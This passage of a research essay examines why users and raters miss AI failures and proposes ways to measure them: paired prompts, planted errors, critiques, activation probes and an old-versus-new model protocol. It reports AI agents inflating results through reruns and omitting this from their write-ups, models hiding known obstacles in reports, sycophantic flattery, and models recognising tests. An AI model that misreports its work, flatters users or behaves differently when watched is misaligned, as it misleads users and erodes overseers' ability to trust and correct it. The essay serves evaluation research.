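Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and many are experts. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, and confidence traps with factual subjects. This fits the idea that detection depends heavily on what the reader can check.

### What a user's silence means

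A developer who looks only for complaints and corrections would overlook most of these failures, whatever the users were thinking. It doesn't follow that the users were fooled. The paper's abstract calls a failure invisible if the user gave no overt sign of a problem, but the annotators' instructions also describe a user who leaves with "a false sense of success". That is a claim about what the user believed, which the annotators could judge only from the tags.

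A user who says nothing may have believed a wrong answer, or may have noticed the mistake and fixed it by hand, turned to a search engine, or decided that it didn't matter. A walkaway can even suggest that the user noticed, since leaving is an obvious response to a useless answer. However, someone who got what they needed and closed the window leaves much the same record as someone who gave up. So 79%, or 88% with the mixed conversations, is closer to an upper bound on how often users missed a problem than to an estimate of it.

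Many users also had no real opportunity to object. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so the record has no later message in which a complaint could appear. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures was 50%. Potts and Sudhof conclude that single-message conversations do not account for most of the invisible failures, but their own figures imply that they do. Let x be the share of all failures that occurred in longer conversations, and let s be the invisible share of the remaining failures:

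0.50 × x + s × (1 − x) = 0.79

Since s can't be more than 1, x can't be more than 0.42. Longer conversations therefore account for at most 0.50 × 0.42, or 0.21, of the 0.79. The remaining 0.58 or more, at least 73% of the invisible failures, occurred in conversations where the user wrote a single message.

The 50% figure is more informative. When something went wrong in a longer conversation, users reacted to at least one problem about half the time. Even this may overstate how often users notice problems, because noticing one is among the reasons people write a second message.

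The labels are uncertain too. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both worked from the report of tags, they agreed 91% of the time on whether a conversation contained an invisible failure. When they read the conversations instead, they agreed only 75% of the time. Potts and Sudhof chose the method with the higher agreement, but two annotators who read the same report will naturally agree more often, even if the report is wrong. Agreement on the underlying tags was modest. For the two tags that the confidence trap depends on, Cohen's kappa was 0.49 (factual errors) and 0.46 (false confidence), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

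### The same prompts, newer models

Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern held for newer models by having four of them answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The annotators found failures in 41.7% of the original answers and in under 10% of the newer models' answers. The vast majority of the newer models' failures were still invisible.

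We can learn almost nothing from the persistence of invisible failures, because the models wrote the new answers for the study and no user saw them. With no user to complain, nearly any failure in such a test will count as invisible, including one that would have angered a real user.

The fall in the failure rate is more meaningful, though less certain than it looks. Potts and Sudhof argue that their annotators could reliably find failures in WildChat because the annotators were far more capable than the models they were judging. By the same reasoning, the annotators should be less reliable on the new models' answers. Three of the four new models had also done the tagging, and Opus 4.6 made the final judgment on its own answers.

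The whole improvement could be an illusion only if the share of failures that annotators caught was less than about a quarter as large for the new answers as for the old ones. A drop of that size is possible, since one judge's detection rate fell by three-quarters in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. But much of the improvement is probably real, because GPT-4.1's answers also had far fewer recorded failures, and GPT-4.1 did none of the tagging.

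The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The calculation above implies that at least about 57% of the single-message conversations in the main sample contained a failure, compared with 41.7% of the original answers in the smaller sample. With 2,000 conversations, the gap is too large to be due to chance, so the sampling or the labelling must have differed.

The tags give a hint about which problems went away. These are the shares of the 2,000 answers that received each tag:

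| Tag | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted off topic | 3.7% | 0% | −100% |
| Stalled the conversation | 8.3% | 0.4% | −95% |
| Answered without clarifying the request | 39.5% | 21.7% | −45% |
| Made a silent assumption | 15.8% | 10.0% | −37% |
| Gave more than the user needed | 17.2% | 27.9% | +62% |

The mix of problems seems to have changed, since those a user would notice immediately almost disappeared while silent assumptions fell by only about a third. This pattern is only suggestive because the annotators barely agreed on the subtler tags (kappa was 0.20 for silent assumptions and 0.10 for answers that gave too much).

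### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat records don't show how a failure got past the developer. OpenAI described one such failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, later the same week, in the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

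| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers had no score to support their impressions, and some worried more about the change in tone and style than about anything they would have called sycophancy.

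The training helps explain why the user trial was a poor safeguard. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial also relied on thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A fault that users liked could therefore raise both the reward in training and the score in the trial. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the training of a commercial product selected for such a fault, and a second measurement of approval was unlikely to reveal it.

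The case is much weaker evidence that users can't see sycophancy, because the problem was obvious within about two days of the full release. The trial users may have noticed it and enjoyed it, at least at first. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which would fit praise that pleases people at first but irritates them within days. The update was one of a series that adjusted GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, so the problem did not come from a leap in capability.

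An update that agreed just as readily but without the gushing would presumably have passed the same checks, and it might have stayed in use much longer than a weekend.

### A leaderboard entry tuned for conversation

Earlier that month, Meta had launched its Llama 4 models with an announcement, reproduced by Willison, that cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was optimised for conversation and was not the version Meta had released. Arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

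Arena then added the released version. Tech Edt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place, which is weak evidence for the exact rank, though the article also describes a clear drop. In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

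The two versions presumably had similar knowledge, so much of the gap probably came from how they wrote. If so, a developer can gain a lot of approval without making a model more capable. But the votes don't show how many errors either version made, or whether voters overlooked more of them in the chattier one. People who wanted a friendly conversation may have preferred the version that was better at it.

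### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing programs and running experiments, and then reports what it did. A person who reads only the report can't notice anything the agent left out.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

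Both write-ups made the results look better than this. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Their transcripts show that both agents recognised this problem, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

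The write-ups also described the agents' methods in detail while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the texts "weren't directly untrue". The problem was missing information, as with an omitted caveat. Their researchers found it because they had the transcripts and checked every result, which took much of the labour the agents were supposed to save.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Those who wrote the two unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale.

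Polished writing did not hide the faults in this case, because the papers had little polish. The human reviewers called the writing "dense and heavily hedged" and said it was hard to tell what mattered, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to rewrite their inscrutable first drafts. The researchers also found no misrepresented results in the final papers. Subordinate agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught each case.

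Automated reviewers also flagged many of the problems. In one paper, the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The human expert called this "proof by example", and the agent's own reviewer also objected that six failed measures did not establish the claim. None of the roughly fifteen rounds of self-review ended in acceptance, but both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether these reviewers could recognise a good one. A separate automated reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

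The graders were unusually hard to fool because they had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. A conference reviewer with a few hours might have missed more. Two papers are also a very small sample.

The contrast between the studies may come from their tasks. Epoch AI's agents had a numerical score to raise, and lucky reruns could raise it. Model capability doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that inflated their results for Epoch AI, yet it reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with it.

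OpenAI has compared an older model with newer ones on a related failure. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on what OpenAI calls "blocker deception". According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

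This is a rise in the failure rate, and the tests did not measure a miss rate. More failures of this kind are still worrying, because if an agent can't open a file and doesn't mention it in its report, a reader has no reason to ask about it.

To find such failures, someone must know what the agent should have done, and that is becoming harder to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the problem of judging work that no program can check. In one of METR's tests, models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff had to score these by hand and considered none of them useful.

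Experts can still find plenty wrong with the work of capable models. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on its own work tasks. METR's finding is about measuring capability and is not direct evidence on whether readers miss more errors. But if only a specialist can establish the ground truth, researchers will have fewer cases from which to calculate a miss rate.

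### Why the records can't separate composition from disguise

In these records, unlike in experiments, models make errors without being instructed to deceive, and the people involved have their own reasons to care about the answer. The GPT-4o case also includes a company's decision to release a model despite a warning, which no experiment on raters covers.

But changes in users' reactions over time would be hard to interpret. Suppose users of an old model object to 30% of its failures, and users of a newer one object to only 15%. Either mechanism could produce exactly those figures, as this invented example shows:

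| | Old model | New model, composition only | New model, disguise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures, as a share of all failures | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Users object to obvious failures | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Users object to subtle failures | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Users object to all failures | 30% | 15% | 15% |

A change in users' habits could produce the same figures even if users notice failures as often as before. If people now find it easier to ask another assistant than to argue with this one, they will object less often to failures of every kind.

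Another weakness of single-case reports is that they include only failures that somebody caught. The GPT-4o update became a case because it was blatant, and researchers found the agents' omissions because they had set up the tasks and examined the work. An increase in published cases could therefore mean more failures, better-disguised failures that investigators eventually caught, or just more investigators.

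Sorting the failures in chat records by type would help show whether users are getting worse at catching confident errors, but the types that Potts and Sudhof use are unsuitable. They count a confident wrong answer as a confidence trap only if the user accepts it, so by definition users never object to one, whether the model is old or new. Researchers would also have to count the confident errors that users challenged.

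## Ways to find failures that readers miss

Complaints and ratings reveal only the failures that people notice, and adjusting the ratings for style doesn't reveal the rest. To find those, an evaluator needs a check whose result doesn't depend on how convincing a response is.

### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt test puts the same question to a model more than once and changes only the user's stance. For the memo about the company logo, an evaluator could attach the same sales figures to three requests:

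- "Sales fell because of the new logo. Draft a memo to the board on what to do."
- "Sales fell, and the new logo had nothing to do with it. Draft a memo to the board on what to do."
- "Sales fell after we changed the logo. Draft a memo to the board on what to do."

(The manager's original request, for a memo on restoring the old logo, would work less well, because reversing it would also change the task.)

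Suppose an assistant writes two memos about the same fall in sales. The first recommends bringing back the old logo, and the second recommends a price cut without mentioning the logo. Both are sober and well organised, and a director who received only one would have no reason to object. But the memos rest on incompatible explanations of the same figures, so an evaluator who compares them can conclude that at least one explanation is unsupported, even without knowing why sales fell.

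The third memo shows what the model writes when nobody suggests an answer. If it lists prices, stock and competitors as possible causes, the model was able to question the user's explanation in the first memo, but the user's stance kept it from doing so. If the third memo also gives the logo as the cause, the problem is poor judgement rather than deference.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would probably satisfy a loan officer who read it alone. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage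 points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn this kind of comparison into a score for sycophancy. They add a sentence in which the user says, with low, medium or high certainty, that a particular answer is right or that it is not. The score is:

S = log₁₀(share choosing the answer when the user favours it / share choosing it when the user opposes it)

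If a model gives a verdict 60% of the time when the user favours it and 30% when the user opposes it, the ratio is 2 and S is 0.30. A score of zero means the user's stance made no difference overall.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 items from each of three datasets. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3). The models were more easily swayed when they had to choose the better of two answers, as automated judges do. On that task, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.25, and Mistral did worst, at 1.35.

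Mistral's average is a little misleading because, if the 12 wordings have equal weight, one of them accounts for more than a third of it. With that wording ("Consider that it's certainly A"), Mistral scored 5.97, a ratio of almost a million. Bhalla and Gligorić add one millionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero, so a score that high means the model chose A about 93% of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user opposed it, which is terrible for a judge. The score also depends on which answer the researcher counts. In the 60% and 30% example, counting the opposite verdict gives log₁₀(70/40), or 0.24, for the same behaviour. It is safer to report the two percentages along with the score.

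### Telling both sides that they are right

The models in that study answered with a single word. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, also examined longer replies. (Several of them also worked on the experiments with advice about quarrels.) Instead of adding a sentence, they took 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then judged each narrator.

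In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the models told both narrators that they were not at fault. If exactly one person is at fault in each conflict, one of the two verdicts in each of these cases was wrong, so at least 24% of all the verdicts were wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that a single reply rarely shows whether a model is affirming too much, partly because users tend to believe what confirms their views.

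The results for two generations of OpenAI's models are especially interesting:

| In response to both narrators, the model... | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| said they were not at fault | 40% | 22% |
| validated their feelings or perspective | 69% | 47% |
| gave vague or hedged advice | 60% | 14% |
| accepted their framing | 74% | 81% |

GPT-5 gave fewer contradictory verdicts and much more direct advice, but it accepted both narrators' framing slightly more often. This is roughly the pattern to expect if developers mainly correct the failures that people notice. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the last three rows depend on GPT-4o's labels.

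Those labels may be poor, particularly for framing. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three annotators at least 83% of the time. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found much lower agreement on newer replies. On the 83 replies where their two annotators agreed about framing, the annotators found the fault in 30% and GPT-4o in 52%. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 64% of these replies, which implies that it missed 6 of the 25 with the fault and wrongly flagged 24 of the 58 without it.

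*FIGS* (2026) points out that these labels also treat warmth as evidence of sycophancy. Replies written to be cold can pass all three. The one-word verdicts avoid both problems because nobody has to interpret them.

Klem and Peters repeated the verdict test on 1,000 pairs with four newer models. They used each model both through its API, the interface for programmers, and through the consumer app. These are the shares of conflicts in which the model sided with both narrators:

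| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Most researchers use the API because it is convenient. Testing through the API would have roughly halved the measured problem for three of these models and nearly doubled it for DeepSeek. An evaluator who tested an old model in the app and its successor through the API could easily mistake the difference between the app and the API for progress.

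The pairs can be faulty. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. If the retelling leaves out what the second narrator did wrong, "not at fault" may be a sensible verdict on both versions. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but most of the effect remained.

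### Sensitivity to social cues

Reversing a stance is only one way to put pressure on a model. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, sent nine open models eight versions of each request. One was neutral, and others expressed confidence, doubt, distress or a wish for reassurance, said that friends agreed with the user, or invited a different view. The last asked for an independent judgement. Huang and colleagues label each answer as sycophantic or not and calculate how often two versions of the same request get different labels. If m of the eight answers are sycophantic, the score for that request is:

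m × (8 − m) / 28

The score is 0.25 if one of the eight answers is sycophantic and reaches its maximum of 0.57 if four are. If all eight are, the score is zero, because a model that always agrees is perfectly stable. The score therefore means little without the rate of sycophancy for the neutral version.

Asking for reassurance had the largest effect. On a subset of the items, it raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points and support for people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong by 15 points. Expressing distress changed agreement by −1 point and support by +5 points. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive on average, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed so much that size can't be the main explanation.

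These tests detect inconsistency, so they miss errors that a model makes regardless of what the user believes. For example, a model that wrongly blames the logo in all three memos would pass. The *ELEPHANT* score also counts only pairs in which the model sides with both narrators, so a model that always told both narrators they were at fault would get a perfect score despite contradicting itself every time.

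Answers can also vary by chance. When Klem and Peters sent identical prompts to the apps three times, the label for framing changed at least once in 26.5% of cases. An evaluator should therefore run each version of a prompt more than once and check whether changing the stance alters the answers more than repetition does.

### Planted errors and hidden answer keys

Paired prompts show how often a model fails. To measure how often readers miss those failures, an evaluator needs responses with faults the evaluator already knows about, and the simplest way to get them is to insert the faults deliberately.

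*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of such material. For one of them, GPT-4 drafted step-by-step solutions to very hard science questions, each ending in a wrong answer. Experts, most of them with doctorates, then revised 165 of the 198 drafts so that the errors would fool a non-expert who had a search engine. They also recorded the first faulty step in each solution, so an evaluator can check whether someone who rejects a solution has found the real error. Without that check, a rater who rejected half of all solutions at random would get credit for catching about half of the wrong ones.

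The evaluator should mix in sound responses and report the miss rate for each kind of error, because an overall rate can hide differences between them. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers missed omissions about twice as often as contradictions.

Planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves. To find the latter, an evaluator can compare a model's own answers with a key that the raters never see, as Zhou did to check the model that trained on its own verdicts. A memo has no answer key, but the evaluator can include a fact in the request that any sound memo has to mention. In the logo case, the attached figures could show that sales began to fall two months *before* the new logo appeared. The evaluator can then detect a missing challenge by checking whether the memo mentions the earlier decline.

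Answer keys can be wrong, or at least disputable. Recchia and colleagues had two doctors check 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments about surgery. At least one doctor found a fault in 1,077 sentences, but both found one in only 598. If an evaluator relied on either doctor alone, many of the errors that readers "missed" would be points on which the doctors disagreed.

How an evaluator selects errors also affects what the results can show. In a collection of programs by the same researchers, every flawed program contains a bug that GPT-4 had failed to find. Those programs are useful for testing other judges, but they can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4 misses ordinary bugs, because its miss rate on them was 100% by design.

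### Holding the error fixed

Planted errors can also show whether readers miss more of a new model's errors because it writes more fluently or because it makes different kinds of errors. The evaluator gives the old and new models the same outline containing an error, such as a depreciation schedule with the wrong working life for a machine, and asks each for a finished text. A specialist then checks that neither model has corrected the error, drawn attention to it or added others.

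The next table extends the worked example from the section on formal arguments. Raters miss 10% of the old model's obvious errors and 70% of its subtle ones. The planted set contains equal numbers of each, so raters miss 40% of the planted errors when the old model writes the text.

| What changed with the new model | Miss rate on each model's own errors | Miss rate on the same planted errors |
|---|---|---|
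| Composition only | 25% → 58% | 40% → 40% |
| Disguise only | 25% → 58% | 40% → 68% |
| Both | 25% → 74% | 40% → 50% |

In the second row, the new model makes the same mix of errors as the old one, but raters now miss 48% of the obvious ones and 88% of the subtle ones. The first two rows have identical figures for the models' own errors, but you can tell them apart by the planted errors.

The main weakness of assigning a model a falsehood is that it may not write as it would when it makes a mistake on its own. One safeguard is to collect errors that the old and new models made naturally and have each model rewrite the other's wrong answers. If raters miss more errors in the new model's wording, whichever model made them, the wording is probably responsible.

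### Help for the rater

An evaluator can also try to help raters find faults. Recchia and colleagues describe an early experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which models wrote critiques pointing out inaccuracies and missing information in summaries. Raters who could read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters without them.

How much this reduces the miss rate depends on the starting point. If raters had found 40 of 100 flaws, they would now find 60, and the miss rate would fall from 60% to 40%. If they had found only 10, they would now find 15, and the miss rate would fall only from 90% to 85%. The tasks were fairly simple. Recchia and colleagues note that harder subjects leave more room for errors that only a specialist can identify.

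McAleese and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code and trained critique models to find them. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check. Its explanations became easier to follow than those of a model trained only to be correct, but its answers were slightly less accurate.

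Critiques bring false alarms, and these get more burdensome as the writer improves. In the tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of responses with a single error but also flagged 29% of sound ones. Suppose a rater investigates everything that such a checker flags:

| | Old model, 20% of responses defective | New model, 5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective responses flagged, per 1,000 | 182 | about 46 |
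| Sound responses flagged, per 1,000 | 232 | about 276 |
| Share of flags that are real | 44% | 14% |

Six out of seven of the checker's warnings about the new model are mistaken, even though the checker has not got worse. A busy rater may well start to ignore them, and then the miss rate will rise again. A critique, like the response it criticises, can also be persuasive and wrong, so raters need a way to check its claims. It helps if the critic has to quote the faulty sentence or name the faulty step.

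Hiring better-qualified raters and giving them more time costs much more and does not always solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues asked doctors 319 multiple-choice medical questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. The doctors could use the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, or roughly 300 hours of work for two doctors. Each doctor's answers matched the official key only 51 to 59% of the time. For 97 of the questions, neither doctor chose the official answer.

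The 40 to 50% figure is only roughly a miss rate, because most of the doctors had trained in Britain and the questions were American, so some of the disagreement may reflect different medical practice. The doctors had also read GPT-4's answer, which was usually wrong and may have influenced them. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that the model did badly on this set. The doctor who answered every question then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The warning made no clear difference to the others. A warning is easy to add, so it is worth trying, but it could also make raters more suspicious of sound answers.

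Access to the source helps only if raters have time to use it, and three minutes was not enough for the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. If a task has a single answer and the judge can find it, the judge can reduce the influence of a polished response by writing down its own answer first, as in Zhou's experiments.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's internal activity differs when it defers to a user, a detector could use that difference to identify deference, however fluent the text is. The usual detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers collect activations from examples labelled sycophantic or not, fit the weights with logistic regression, and test the probe on examples not used in fitting.

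*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) provides some evidence that activations contain information the text lacks, but whether probing them finds hidden failures apparently depends on the model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe of the activations was about 15 points more accurate than a detector that had only the text. For two Qwen models, the advantage was 3 to 5 points and appeared only for strong sycophancy. For a Falcon model, most of the signal may have been in the wording, so a probe would add little.

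Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive accuracy, in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write a neutral reply, then rewrite it into three increasingly sycophantic versions and three increasingly dismissive ones. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, broke the model's activations down into 65,536 features, each ideally representing a single concept. The researchers then trained a classifier on only the features whose average strength rose at every step toward sycophancy or toward dismissiveness.

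The classifier sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and dismissive with 98.3% accuracy, and it did at least as well on three new kinds of scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read only the text, reached 60 to 64%. Some of Gemini's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable, because the "neutral" label was doubtful. Another Gemini model gave the replies with that label an average sycophancy score of 6 on a scale from −10 to 10.

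A larger problem is what the classifier learned to detect. The strongly sycophantic replies were absurd, with phrases such as "Most Illustrious Leader" and descriptions of kneeling, and no reader would need a probe to notice them. Bohacek and colleagues also measured how closely the selected features tracked various qualities of the replies:

| Quality of the reply | Correlation with the features |
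|---|---|
| Open flattery | 0.75 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.71 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.69 |
| Politeness | 0.33 |
| Submissive language | 0.26 |
| Conforming to the user's beliefs | 0.03 |
| Failing to correct a false assumption | 0.03 |

The last two correlations were no better than those for random features. The detector is therefore excellent for flattery, but there is no evidence that it can find polished acquiescence or framing acceptance. This is partly because the training replies rarely failed to correct a false assumption, with an average score of 0.16 out of 4. A much better training set would use replies that differ only in whether they challenge the premise, such as pairs of logo memos with the same tone and length.

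A probe needs labelled examples of failures, so somebody has to find them first. Even then, it may miss new kinds of failure, as the probe in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for the leading commercial models.

### Limits that the methods share

A model is sometimes right to change its answer to suit the user. The manager may have heard customers complain about the logo, in which case the manager's opinion is evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić therefore added an evidence test. When they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, the user's stance had almost no effect on its answers, but real evidence for or against a claim still changed them. An evaluator could similarly add a fourth version of the logo request, with a survey attached in which former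 customers blame the logo, to check whether the assistant still ignores the logo when there is evidence against it.

Many questions also have no answer key and no obvious opposite. An evaluator can build a fact into the logo request because they have already thought of the untested cause, but they can't plant an omission that hasn't occurred to them. A low miss rate on planted errors therefore applies only to the kinds of error they included.

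Recent models often recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's November 2026 tests, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which, in 96% of cases, an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

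If models behave better when they suspect a test, evaluators will underestimate the failure rate, and the error may be larger for newer models. Paired prompts are less prone to this problem than many other tests because each version can look like an ordinary request when sent in a separate conversation. Tasks with a planted clue are easier to recognise as tests. Evaluators can partly check for the problem by comparing the failure rate on test prompts with the rate on similar requests from real users who have agreed to share them.

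### A protocol for comparing an old model with a new one

The following steps combine these methods. They assume that the evaluator can query both models and can afford some specialist time.

1. **Choose the tasks.** Use requests that people really make, and write down what a sound response must contain before reading any responses. Build a checkable fact into requests that have no single answer. Test both models in the same way, preferably in the app that people use.
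2. **Find each model's own failures.** Have specialists, or a program where possible, check both models' responses to the same tasks and sort the failures by what went wrong. This gives the failure rate for each kind. If the new model fails only 5% of the time, it takes about 2,000 responses to collect 100 failures, so this step will probably be the most expensive.
3. **Run paired prompts.** Send versions with the user's stance stated, reversed and removed, plus one with real evidence. Use a new conversation each time and repeat every version. Report how often the answers conflict, along with how often they conflict when the prompt stays the same.
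4. **Measure what raters miss.** Show ordinary raters a shuffled mix of sound and defective responses, one at a time and without model names, and give them their usual amount of time. Ask them to point to any fault. Calculate the miss rate for each kind of error, the share of sound responses that they reject, and the undetected failure rate. Do the same for any automated judge.
5. **Hold the errors fixed.** Have both models write up the same planted errors, and show each rater only one version of each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 50%, the evaluator needs about 390 independent verdicts on each model's texts.
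6. **Test the remedies.** Give some of the raters critiques, sources or more time, and see which of these lowers the miss rate for the new model, and at what cost in false alarms.
7. **Compare the results by kind of error.** If raters miss the same planted errors more often in the new model's texts, the new model disguises them better. If they miss the planted errors equally often but miss a larger share of the new model's own errors, the mix of errors has probably changed. To decide which model to use, compare the undetected failure rates, and give more weight to the kinds of error that would do the most harm.
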